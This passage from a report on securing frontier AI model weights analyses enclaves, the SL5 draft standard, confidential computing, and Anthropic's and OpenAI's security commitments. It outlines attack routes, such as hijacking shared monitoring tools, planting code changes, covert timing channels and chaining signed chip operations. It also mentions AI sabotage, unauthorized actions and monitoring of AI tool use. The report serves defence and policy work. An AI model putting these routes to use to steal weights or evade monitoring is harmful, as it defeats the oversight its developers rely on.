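The right-hand column applies if the developer requires two people for every sensitive operation. This rule makes a successful theft about a hundred times less likely when 20 people have access, but only about four times less likely when 500 do, so the developer still needs to keep the number of people with access small. The figures are invented, and assuming that employees become thieves independently of one another could overstate or understate the risk. Two unrelated thieves would probably not cooperate, but a spy who has recruited one employee can ask that person for help in choosing another.

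The work needed around the weights is one argument that the cut is infeasible. At SL5, Thiergart and colleagues let only custodians enter the protected areas unescorted and require two authorized people to be present at all times. Custodians must escort everyone else, including vendors' technicians and staff at SenL-4. If a site operates around the clock, keeping two custodians on duty takes 336 hours a week, which is more than eight full-time jobs, or about ten people after allowing for holidays and illness. Three sites would need about thirty custodians, before counting any researchers with access. A developer could keep the total in the low tens at one site, and perhaps at two if it had few other custodians.

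Others may think it unnecessary to cut the number of people with access to the weights, because restricted interfaces provide much of the same protection. With such an interface, 500 people can use a model while only 20 have direct access to its weights. The two sides might then agree on a short list of people with direct access, since most of the others could still do their jobs. The short list would hinder fine-tuning and interpretability researchers the most.

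An interface also shifts some trust to the people who build and maintain it. In the earlier example, the number of people with access to run A's weights could be 15, 60 or more than 400, depending on whether the developer counts those with permission to read them, administrators who could grant themselves permission, or everyone who could change a program that reads them. A limit in the low tens of people would do little against a capable attacker if it applied only to the 15. Applying it to the other groups would mean giving run A its own administrators and its own reviewed code.

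## Separating a high-risk run from the rest of the organization

If run A needs its own administrators and reviewed code, the developer could go further and take it off every shared system. An attacker can't reach run A through a sign-on service that run A doesn't use, so a run that shares nothing could in principle be much safer than the rest of the company. Defense contractors have long separated work this way, building airliners in one plant and secret aircraft in another without guarding both alike.

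To do the same, the developer would have to duplicate every system on which run A's security depends.

| What run A would need for itself | How an attacker could use a shared one | What still connects run A to others |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and host machines | Control a machine's operating system and read run A's memory | Chip makers and repair technicians |
| Storage | Copy checkpoints with an administrator's account or an old program account | Backups and copies that staff export |
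| Network | Move from another project's machines to run A's | Links that carry data in and results out |
| Identity system and keys | Add a name to the access list and decrypt the checkpoints | Staff who use the same device or password elsewhere |
| Build system | Plant a change in a library that run A's job loads | Outside packages and improvements from other runs |
| Vetted staff | Recruit or blackmail someone who works on several runs | Former team members and what they remember |
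| Monitoring | Switch off the alarms, or use the monitoring software's own access | Outside security vendors |

Security software often has permission to read files and run commands on every machine it monitors, so an attacker who controls a shared monitoring tool may not need any other route into the high-risk run. This risk is easy to overlook because people think of monitoring as a defense.

The right-hand column is never empty, because run A needs data and code from outside and its results have to reach somebody. In the cost model, separation removes the shared route, so run A's protection becomes the cost of the cheapest remaining crossing.

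### Older rules for mixing sensitive and ordinary work

US federal agencies have had to decide for decades how to protect a computer system that holds both sensitive and routine information. They rate each system as low, moderate or high impact, based on the harm that a breach could do. Radack (2004), in *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199*, explained the method. An agency rates each kind of information separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability, which means that people can use the system when they need it. The system then takes the highest rating of anything on it:

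system's rating for an objective = the highest rating for that objective among all the information on the system

In Radack's example, an agency's purchasing system holds contract information rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability. It also holds routine administrative information rated low on all three. The whole system takes on the contract information's ratings, so the routine information gets more protection than it needs.

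Specialists call this the high-water mark. *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), from the US standards agency NIST, applies it a second time by giving the system one overall level, equal to the highest of its three ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST reasoned that a breach of one of these usually affects the others. For example, somebody who can alter a password file can soon read the files those passwords protect.

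CNSS (2014), the committee that sets security rules for US national security systems, did not adopt NIST's high-water mark and instead rates the three objectives separately. A system can then need very strong secrecy but only modest availability, as run A's weights probably do. This disagreement is about how to combine the three objectives, so it gives no reason to keep secret and routine information together under routine protection.

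The high-water mark also applies to the information a system needs to work. According to Radack, agencies must protect password files, network routing tables and encryption key data at the level of the most sensitive user information. By this rule, the file that stores run A's access list needs run A's level of protection, even though it contains only names and permissions.

NIST's catalog of security controls extends the idea to defenses that several systems share, such as access control or guards at a building. In an earlier revision, its section on *security control designations* calls for organizations to build a shared control for the most demanding system that relies on it. If the shared control falls short, that system's owner can accept the risk or add measures to make up for it. This exception resembles a per-run tier, and it has the same weakness when the added measures depend on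 the shared control.

But these standards rate information systems, not whole agencies. An agency can own one high-impact system and fifty low-impact ones if it draws real boundaries between them. If all twenty runs use one system, they all get run A's rating. If the developer moves run A to its own system, only run A and the controls it still shares with other runs need the high rating.

#### Classified computers

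The US military has long run many classified computers in a mode called system high. Every user must hold a clearance and formal approval for everything on the machine, so the operators don't have to trust the software to keep people with different clearances apart. The drawback is that the military must clear people for secrets their jobs don't require. A developer that adopted system high would have to vet everyone who uses the shared cluster as strictly as it vets run A's own team.

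A multilevel system avoids this by letting people with different clearances share one machine while limiting each to the information they may see. A developer attempts the same when it puts run A in a special tier on a shared cluster. This separation is difficult because the software enforcing it has to withstand every user, including the least trusted. Programs can also leak information through side effects. For example, a program that can read secrets might keep the processor busy to signal a one and idle to signal a zero, while a program without that access detects the signal by timing its own work.

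Frontier weights are too large to steal through this particular leak. At one bit per second, 2 terabytes would take about 500,000 years to leak. A 256-bit encryption key would take about four minutes, so a developer with a shared machine should worry more about the keys to the weights than the weights themselves.

The US government mostly keeps separate networks for different levels of secrecy and passes selected data between them through guards, devices that inspect and filter each transfer. The advanced filtering that guards need is generally not sold as a standard commercial product, according to a NIST discussion that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce. A developer therefore could not simply buy a guard and place it between run A and the other nineteen runs.

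#### Contractors, card payments and cleared companies

The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings of a weapon. An assessment includes the machines that hold the drawings and the systems that protect those machines, which can include the company's sign-on service and monitoring tools. A contractor may seek certification for one enclave instead of its whole network, but it has to separate that enclave from everything it leaves out.

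The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, applies to systems that store or process card numbers, systems with open connections to them, and systems that could affect their security. A shop may leave its network undivided, but then the whole network falls under the standard. To exclude a machine, the shop has to isolate it so well that the card data would stay safe even if an attacker controlled that machine. Shops that rely on this isolation must test it regularly.

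A developer could apply this test to each shared system by asking whether run A's weights would stay safe if an attacker completely controlled that system. The system that books meeting rooms would probably pass. Laptop management, the cluster scheduler and the help desk's ability to reset accounts would fail, so each would need either run A's level of protection or a replacement that only run A uses.

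Before a US company may do classified work, the government has to clear the company itself, which includes examining its ownership and any foreign control and clearing its most senior managers. Very sensitive programs also have their own lists of approved people, and often their own rooms and networks. The airliner plant can keep its ordinary computers, but the executives in charge of both it and the classified plant need clearances. An AI developer's enclave would also need trustworthy executives, because anyone who can order its staff to make an exception is a dependency it shares with the rest of the company.

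These regulators all require a system to meet the requirements of any sensitive system it connects to or can influence, unless the organization separates the two. This is evidence of how experienced institutions manage the problem, but weaker evidence of how well the method works. Regulators also like rules that assign one level to everything inside a boundary because auditors can check them easily.

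### Two boundaries in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard applies this logic to AI by placing one boundary inside another. The outer boundary surrounds the SL5 Network, which is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Inside it, inner boundaries surround Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights of covered models. A model is covered if it has passed a capability threshold that the organization itself has chosen as requiring SL5.

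| Area | What happens there | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Weight Enclaves | Training, use, fine-tuning and interpretability research on covered models | Only tested and signed code; a hardware cap on outgoing data; one facility for each enclave |
| Rest of the SL5 Network | Research experiments and work with lower-risk models | No outside connections; hardened and shielded rooms; unreviewed code only in confined environments |
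| Rest of the company | Public services and ordinary office work | No network path to protected information |

A researcher who wanted to change how run A's model learns would start in the middle area, where she might write the code and try it on a lower-risk model. She would then submit the code for testing and signing, and machines inside the enclave would run it on run A's weights and return a summary through the capped link. If run A's model wrote its own experiment, the experiment would run in a confined environment outside the enclave, away from the weights.

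The draft therefore separates machines by model only if they touch covered weights. The air gap, rooms, staff vetting, supplier checks and data screening protect everything on the SL5 Network. A lower-risk model on that network gets far more protection than its own risk would justify, because the people and programs around it also work with the enclaves.

The draft partly supports the case for separation, because most of a company could stay at its ordinary baseline. Ordinary offices may share a building with the SL5 Network if no network path connects them. But the draft adds the stricter tier, the Weight Enclave, only where the surrounding systems are already very strong, not directly on an ordinary company network. RAND's levels build on one another in much the same way.

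A developer also couldn't keep the outer area small by admitting only the finished run. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect research and software that could help a rival build a comparable model, as well as the models' inputs and outputs. If run A's training recipe came from trial runs and unpublished methods, those belong inside too. A developer with one covered model out of twenty might end up with half of its research on the SL5 Network.

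#### What can still cross

An air gap stops an intruder who needs a live connection, but the model still has to train on outside data. The draft requires the organization to receive all outside data in a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems. Automated tools screen the data there for attacks, such as training examples designed to give the model a hidden weakness, and people review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that even the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

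Researchers may not want to live near a data center, so the SL5 Network can include offices elsewhere, such as in San Francisco. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different maker, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The draft leaves open whether such long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state at all.

Each office on the network also has to meet the physical rules for rooms that hold protected information. The draft adapts these rules from the US government's standards for rooms where staff handle its most sensitive intelligence. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. The rules ban cameras, microphones and video calls, and staff may not bring in wireless devices. In the enclaves, the racks that hold covered models need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels (a factor of ten billion in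 power), so that nobody can reconstruct data from the machines' stray emissions.

Thiergart and colleagues would apply fewer of the physical rules to an organization that worries only about theft of weights and keys than to one that also worries about sabotage or theft of its methods. They leave open whether each enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

The design is unproven. The draft lists security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic as contributors but notes that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. MATS, a research training program, reports that Thiergart's team is building prototype SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier developers. The draft also lets a company's own chief security officer certify its rooms, and leaves open whether that gives as much assurance as government approval. Certification by an outside tester who had tried to break in would be more convincing.

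### Measures that stop short of an enclave

A developer that can't build an enclave soon could separate only the functions that matter most. Three measures are common candidates, and each blocks only some attack paths.

| Measure for run A | Path it closes | Path it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encryption keys | A storage administrator, or a thief with a backup, gets files that nobody else can read | Machines that hold the decrypted weights; an approved user's account |
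| Two-person approval | One dishonest employee or one stolen account acts alone | An administrator who can create a second approver; malicious code inside the job |
| Confidential computing | The operator of the host machine reads the weights in memory | Approved code that leaks; physical attacks on the chip |

Separate keys and two-person approval add little protection if an attacker can create approved accounts. That is why, in the earlier cost example, releasing the weights only through an interface that requires two approvals raised run A's protection by just one unit, to 12.

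If the developer splits the decryption key among the approvers' own devices, the attacker needs the full 25 units to defeat the interface. The shared route then takes 2 + 5 + 25 = 32 units, so the team route becomes the easiest at 28. Run A's protection rises from 12 to 28 without any change to the identity system. Separating one small component can therefore add a lot of protection, provided the attacker has to control that component.

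The earlier example did not include a route through the code. An attacker might take over the laptop of someone who contributes to a shared library (2 units), get a malicious change past review (4) and send the weights out from inside the job (3). This route lowers run A's protection to 9 units, no matter how carefully the approvers guard their devices. The developer would have to strengthen or duplicate the build system before the split key could provide its full benefit.

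#### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is the hardest of the three measures to put in place, and it addresses a path that the others leave open. The host machine that controls an accelerator can normally read the unencrypted weights in its memory, and a cloud company's technicians may control that host. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues want, the accelerator protects itself:

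1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each accelerator, which gives the chip an identity that nobody can copy.
2. When the accelerator starts, it records which software it has loaded and signs the record with a protected key. Engineers call the signed record an attestation.
3. The service that holds the weights checks the attestation and sends them, encrypted, only if the chip is genuine and runs approved software.
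4. The accelerator blocks the host from part of its memory, decrypts the weights there and computes with them.
5. It encrypts whatever it produces before it lets the host back in.

With all five steps in place, someone who controls the host sees only encrypted data. The developer could then use rented machines for run A without trusting everyone who administers them. Otherwise, it would have to buy hardware or extend its vetting to another company's staff.

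Current chips do not complete these steps by themselves. Nvidia's Blackwell relies on the machine's main processor both to isolate its memory and to verify code, so a flaw in that processor could undermine both protections. The draft also calls for tamper protection around the compute cores, because commercial products don't cover physical attacks.

An attacker can also combine operations that are harmless on their own. For example, one approved operation might copy numbers between parts of the chip's memory, and another might export results. A hostile host could use the first to copy a slice of the weights into the results area and the second to export it. Both operations carry valid signatures, so checking each one separately would not reveal the attack.

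Thiergart and colleagues see two promising remedies. The chip's built-in software could accept operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also removes the user's need to trust the main processor. Alternatively, the developer could combine many operations into a single verified block that never exposes the weights between steps. This second approach doesn't need the chip maker's help, but it makes the developer's software more complicated.

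Confidential computing replaces trust in the people who run the machines with trust in the chip maker and the developer's build system. Even chips with no security flaws would run whatever code the developer had signed, including a malicious change that had passed review.

### What separation costs and how long it takes

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's essay for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would need tens of billions of dollars. Nevo, who also co-wrote RAND's report on weights, proposes that the government own them and run them in partnership with companies. The estimate doesn't separate the cost of security from the already high cost of an ordinary AI data center, so it doesn't show how much more a developer would pay for SL5.

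Nevo wrote that if US security depended tomorrow on protecting the country's AI systems from hostile states, the United States would still be years away from doing so. No existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states. Part of the delay comes from hardware, because chip makers have to include security features before they finish a chip's design, and developers can't add them after the chips arrive. Secure buildings, supplier checks and teams of vetted staff also take a long time to establish, and Thiergart considers US government clearances too slow for the AI industry.

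The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. This timeline depends on the buildings, chips and organization already being in place. No developer has yet shown it can do this. Even if one did, run A's weights would stay at their old level of protection for up to six months after the decision, unless the developer stopped using them or moved them somewhere safer.

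Nevo's proposal for pilot sites would shorten that gap. The government would first build small secure facilities that can run models but can't train them from scratch. It would use them to test the technology and train staff, and in an emergency it could use them to house models that turn out after training to need the strongest protection. Such a site could hold run A's finished weights, but it wouldn't prevent a theft during training, and the developer would still have to find and delete every copy on its own systems.

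Separation at SL3 or SL4 should be quicker because it does not need new chips or shielded buildings. OpenAI moved some of its Astra work into stricter environments within a single summer, and haste may explain some of the harm to its research. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post for chief information security officers at AI companies, warns that productivity suffers much more if a company waits until security becomes critical and then forces engineers onto whatever solution it can build quickly.

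Isolation makes daily work harder for the people inside. They can't look something up online from the machines they work on, install a new package when they need it or join a video call from their desks. Thiergart also doubted that top engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data center, which helps explain why the draft provides for city offices. These offices let people live in cities, but each one adds rooms to guard, staff to vet and a link to encrypt.

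### Which runs share the enclave

Most of these costs hardly depend on how many runs the enclave holds. A site needs about ten custodians whether it holds one covered model or five. The same applies to the shielded rooms, the separate identity system, the code reviewers and the people who screen incoming data. A developer that has paid for them has a strong reason to put every high-risk run inside.

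Sharing an enclave also saves chips. If five high-risk projects each follow the earlier pattern of 1,000 chips in a busy week and 100 in a quiet one, separate enclaves would need 5,000 chips in total. One enclave with 3,200 chips can supply three busy projects and two quiet ones, which is enough in about 98 percent of weeks. An enclave for run A alone would use less than a third of its chips on average.

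The runs inside would then share an identity system, administrators and code, so the high-water mark applies again within the enclave. With 15 people on each of five separate teams, 75 people would work in it instead of 15. At the earlier chance of 1 in 1,000 per person per year, the risk that at least one of them is compromised in a given year rises from about 1.5 percent to 7.2 percent. The developer can limit the damage by giving each run its own keys and access list, and all five would still be much better protected than on the ordinary cluster.

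A developer could also build several enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues allow this but forbid direct network connections between them, so any large transfer would have to be made on encrypted physical media. This would work for a finished checkpoint but would be a serious obstacle for two runs that exchange data every hour. Runs that depend on each other's checkpoints or training data therefore tend to end up in the same enclave, and a typical enclave will serve a group of related high-risk runs rather than a single run.

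An enclave for one run is most plausible for a small, specialized model, such as one that a few researchers train on dangerous biological data. The run would need few chips, a short access list and little code from other teams, and the developer could dismantle the enclave afterward. But an attacker could copy small weights out quickly even under a tight cap on outgoing data, so the developer would have to rely more heavily on the enclave's staff, signed code and control over every copy of the weights.

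## What company policies and laws attach security to

Enclaves are expensive, so a developer is more likely to build one in time if a rule requires it. Several AI companies have published policies promising stronger security for more capable models, and lawmakers have begun to add legal requirements. How much these rules help run A depends on what each one protects (a model, a set of weights or the company's systems), when it takes effect, and whether it covers a model still in training. A rule that takes effect when staff test the finished model does not protect the checkpoints that run A saves during the months of training before then.

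### Security as a response to capability

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* began in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of capability, such as the ability to help someone create a dangerous weapon, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights. The policy applied these safeguards to individual models, based on tests of each model's abilities.

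Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The term originally described models too, but in October 2024 the company limited it to safeguards so that it could match them to particular capabilities instead of broad classes of model. In the same revision, it described models as "stored under ASL-2 safeguards". That wording is closer to how security works, because it describes a protected place and whatever is in it.

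Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version that took effect in May 2025, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This covered models still in training, but Anthropic could act on it only if it knew what a model could do. Since October 2024, it had scheduled comprehensive assessments after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better methods, or after six months of improvements made after training. The earlier interval of three months had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. A training run could therefore progress far between assessments.

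### What ASL-3 covered

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or similar weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, stayed at ASL-2, so the company formally had different security standards for the two models.

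In practice it is hard to divide the controls between two models. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for ASL-3 security with 17 kinds of control. Four of them mention the weights:

- temporary, approved access to the weights instead of permanent access;
- research tools that work without direct access to them;
- monitoring of who opens them;
- decoys, including fake weights.

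The other thirteen controls apply to the whole company. They include rules about which programs may run on staff laptops, scans of outside software packages, audits of cloud settings, hardware purchases from vetted makers, and searches of the premises for listening devices. Even the control on access to the weights requires review of production code, which affects engineers who never work with the most capable model.

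If Anthropic carried out this plan, Sonnet 4 benefited from most of ASL-3 security whatever its official level. Both models depended on the same laptops, packages and cloud accounts, and a company gains nothing by patching only the laptops of people who work on Opus. Anthropic could more easily limit deployment safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, to Opus 4, because these run alongside a model and can be switched on for just one.

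In the month of the activation, Anthropic also widened the group of attackers that ASL-3 security excluded, from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than a theft. Few employees could steal a model, so Anthropic thought they hardly changed the risk.

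This argument may well be right for Opus 4. It is a weaker basis for securing a company, because the sign-on service and build system that protected Opus 4 would also serve later models, and a state that stole one of those models could do far more damage. RAND's SL3, by comparison, should stop an employee with significant access.

### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two sets of measures differ most on weight security.

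| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new types | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, across more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
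| AI systems in positions where they could carry out sabotage with catastrophic effects | Publish the systems' capabilities, the monitoring and the remaining risk | Internal compartments, code review and limits on what the systems may do |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams | Research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers; central logs of all critical development work | Security roughly at SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

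SL4 appears only among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. Even that recommendation would be calibrated to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, so developers who all joined such a regime would not have to guard against theft by one another. This would probably not lower the requirement much, because intelligence services outside the regime would remain a threat.

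None of the four thresholds concerns cyberattacks, so even if run A's model were dangerously good at breaking into networks, that ability alone would not trigger any of the listed measures.

Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. "Highly capable" means past the threshold for automated research, which means either that the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost or that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. A model that could help build a biological weapon but is below this threshold would not trigger either commitment. Anthropic says it remains free to pause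 in other cases and would strongly consider doing so.

The company also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers public models, and unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally if they pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. Between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model meets this description. If a model trains for three months, and staff start using it and recognize its risk on the day training ends, the analysis could come out as late as four months after training began. Checkpoints would have existed for most of that time.

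This is a duty to disclose, and Anthropic's existing protections apply in the meantime. But outsiders would learn how the company judged the risk only after the period when run A was most exposed to its shared research systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on weight security in its chapter on misaligned models, next to the isolation of training jobs and the review of code changes, as one of the barriers meant to hold back the company's own AI.

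Anthropic used to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held its regular clearance. Its July policy requires only that at least 200 employees see them, because some information is sensitive enough to need more internal compartments as the company grows.

### How OpenAI secured Astra

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Critical rule therefore covers training, but only after OpenAI has assessed the model.

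For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on the night of August 6 the company concluded, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days, that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

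OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened security requirements. Axios wrote in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns.

OpenAI acted before it had proof, so its practice is stricter than a literal reading of its threshold. But by then Astra had already been through training and testing in research systems that OpenAI now considered inadequate for it. Tightening those systems could not protect any copy that might already have left them.

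The measures that OpenAI described between August and November differ in how much they help the company's less capable models.

| Measure | What it applied to | Effect on a less capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Pause of work below the new standard | Internal work involving Astra | None |
| Monitoring whenever the model uses tools | All use of Astra, from August 7 | None |
| Monitoring of training by reinforcement and of evaluations that involve tools | Models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model | Covered if it is as capable as Sol |
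| Stronger encryption and protection of weights | Higher-capability models and related work | Depends on where OpenAI draws the line |
| Strictest security requirements | Work with Astra or cyber models, and all other cyber work | Covered if the work concerns cyberattacks |
| Removal of vulnerable shared services, fewer permanent privileges, better security logs | The research environment | Covered |
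| No internet access during frontier training | The whole cluster | Covered if it trains there |

The first two rows are a per-run tier. OpenAI could apply them quickly because a company can stop a job or monitor a model without rebuilding anything. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing it covers, so a model running on 10,000 chips would need roughly 2,000 more. The last two rows required engineering work on systems that other projects use. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment jobs to the new environments first, to limit how long the security work delayed research meant to make Astra safer.

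The rule about internet access came later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes network barriers that cut an entire cluster off from the internet, with virtual machines separating each job from the underlying computer. The network barriers also make it harder for a thief to send weights straight out of the cluster, and they apply to every run there, however capable its model is thought to be.

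#### Theft in OpenAI's account of the risk

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, confirmed that the model was Critical. It said safeguards had to cover two pathways to severe cyber harm, malicious people using Astra and Astra taking unauthorized actions by itself. It did not list theft of the weights as a pathway.

Theft would still defeat much of the protection OpenAI described. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a stolen copy may not keep those refusals. OpenAI also planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, but a thief would have those abilities without being in the group.

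In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. Someone who stole Astra might therefore find zero-days with less effort, which would make many of the steps in stealing other developers' weights easier. How much easier is uncertain, since defenders can use similar models to find and fix the same flaws first.

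OpenAI may have considered theft a matter for its ordinary security program. Its August 7 list included better protection and encryption of weights, but OpenAI did not give a RAND security level or name the attackers these protections should stop in any of its August and September posts on Astra. Withholding some information is reasonable, since RAND's own SL4 benchmark treats details of weight security as sensitive. A company could still name the class of attacker without revealing how its defenses work.

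#### Restarting before the next model exists

On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had held back longest, which was for future versions of Astra, after putting new safety and security requirements in place for the run's training environment. It still held back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI inferred the danger of its next model from the current one and set a condition on the place where the next one would train, so the duty did not depend on a finished model's test results. This order matters for any run whose abilities nobody has measured. The condition also caused a delay, and three weeks passed between the August 7 announcement and the restart. OpenAI could do this because it had Astra to reason from, but a developer whose run A is its first dangerous model has no such predecessor.

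### Comparing the commitments

Side by side, the companies' own texts answer the three questions differently, and Anthropic's answer changed between 2025 and 2026.

| Text | What security attaches to | When the duty begins | Models still in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | A model capable of catastrophic harm | Before training or deployment | Covered, if Anthropic knows what the model can do |
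| Anthropic's 2026 policy, own plan | Protections the company already runs | In force now, with additions at each threshold | No separate rule |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy, recommendations | A developer's case that theft will not cause catastrophe | When a model crosses a threshold | No separate rule |
| OpenAI's framework, High | A model | Before deployment | Outside the deployment rule |
| OpenAI's framework, Critical | A model | When it reaches the threshold | Covered from then on |
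| OpenAI's requirements for Astra in August 2026 | Work with Astra, cyber work and shared research systems | When OpenAI could not rule out Critical | Covered |

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly pairs capability thresholds with recommended security levels modeled on RAND's.

### Laws that start from computing power

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, regardless of what those models can do. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, the cybersecurity practices that protect their unreleased weights from theft and tampering. A developer can estimate a run's total calculations before it starts, so this threshold is far easier to apply to run A than one based on biological or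 cyber skills. But the statute sets no minimum level of protection, so a company could comply by publishing and following a plan to reach either SL2 or SL4.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the EU AI Act. Its signatories promise adequate cybersecurity for their most powerful models and the physical infrastructure behind them throughout each model's life, including training. They also have to state which attackers their security should stop. However, the security commitment exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. The exemption is sensible if the only worry is theft of the exempt model, since a thief could download something better. It makes less sense when that model shares a cluster, a build system or administrators with run A, because run A's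 security then depends on the signatory counting those shared systems as part of run A's infrastructure.

Companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with the California law and the EU Code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. One chapter sorts risks such as cyber offense and loss of control into tiers, and another covers managing security. Anthropic likewise deals with the specific definitions in laws such as SB 53 outside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

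The companies have also proposed rules that would attach security to different things. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, the companies that host models, those that offer them to the public, and users to secure "the systems they control". This rule would cover a cloud provider that holds copies of run A's weights, which suits the way attacks spread through shared systems. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to assess security risks before they start training a new frontier model. Regulators could then block the training if they judged the risk unacceptable. His rule would apply earlier than any of the companies' present thresholds, but it would require judging a model that did not yet exist.

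### Anthropic's restricted clusters

Mathur reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next frontier model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it requires before this stage, and wanted time to improve the safeguards around its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei might extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January.

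Some security work separates sensitive runs from others. Anthropic trains and runs its most sensitive frontier models in highly restricted clusters, and it plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. These clusters serve a class of models rather than a single model, as the economics of enclaves would suggest. The plan to move research fits the warning from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that methods spread further than weights.

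Other work covers the whole company. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number that Amodei considered representative of what AI tools were finding across the industry. The count does not show how many of those issues could have helped an attacker reach the weights. Anthropic is also replacing outside software packages with its own, and it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. That it held back the run while it fixed so much else suggests it did not believe isolating the run would be enough to protect it.

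This is the clearest case so far of a developer setting a security condition on the start of a run. It also went further than the July policy spells out, since Anthropic's firm promises to delay in that policy depend on models being highly capable and on what competitors are doing. The evidence is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot yet say how hard the new clusters would be to break into.

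### Objections to the commitments

Critics say the companies promise too little and word their promises too loosely. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expressed moderate concern about the thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework, especially for cyberattacks, and pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

Astra partly supports this. OpenAI defined and began to apply many of its new security requirements in the weeks when it was already dealing with a possibly Critical model. But it also stopped work, and accepted what it described as great cost and delay. A looser framework lets a company respond to what it has just learned, but also lets it decide when its response is sufficient. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and management may approve or reject them, with oversight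 from a board committee. OpenAI has since promised to revise the framework so that it covers monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment.

Anthropic's critics focus on its February 2026 policy rewrite, which dropped its earlier promise to pause. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays Nathan Calvin's complaints, including that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objects that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. That gap matters for weight security because a model in internal use is already copied onto many machines, and many staff accounts can reach it.

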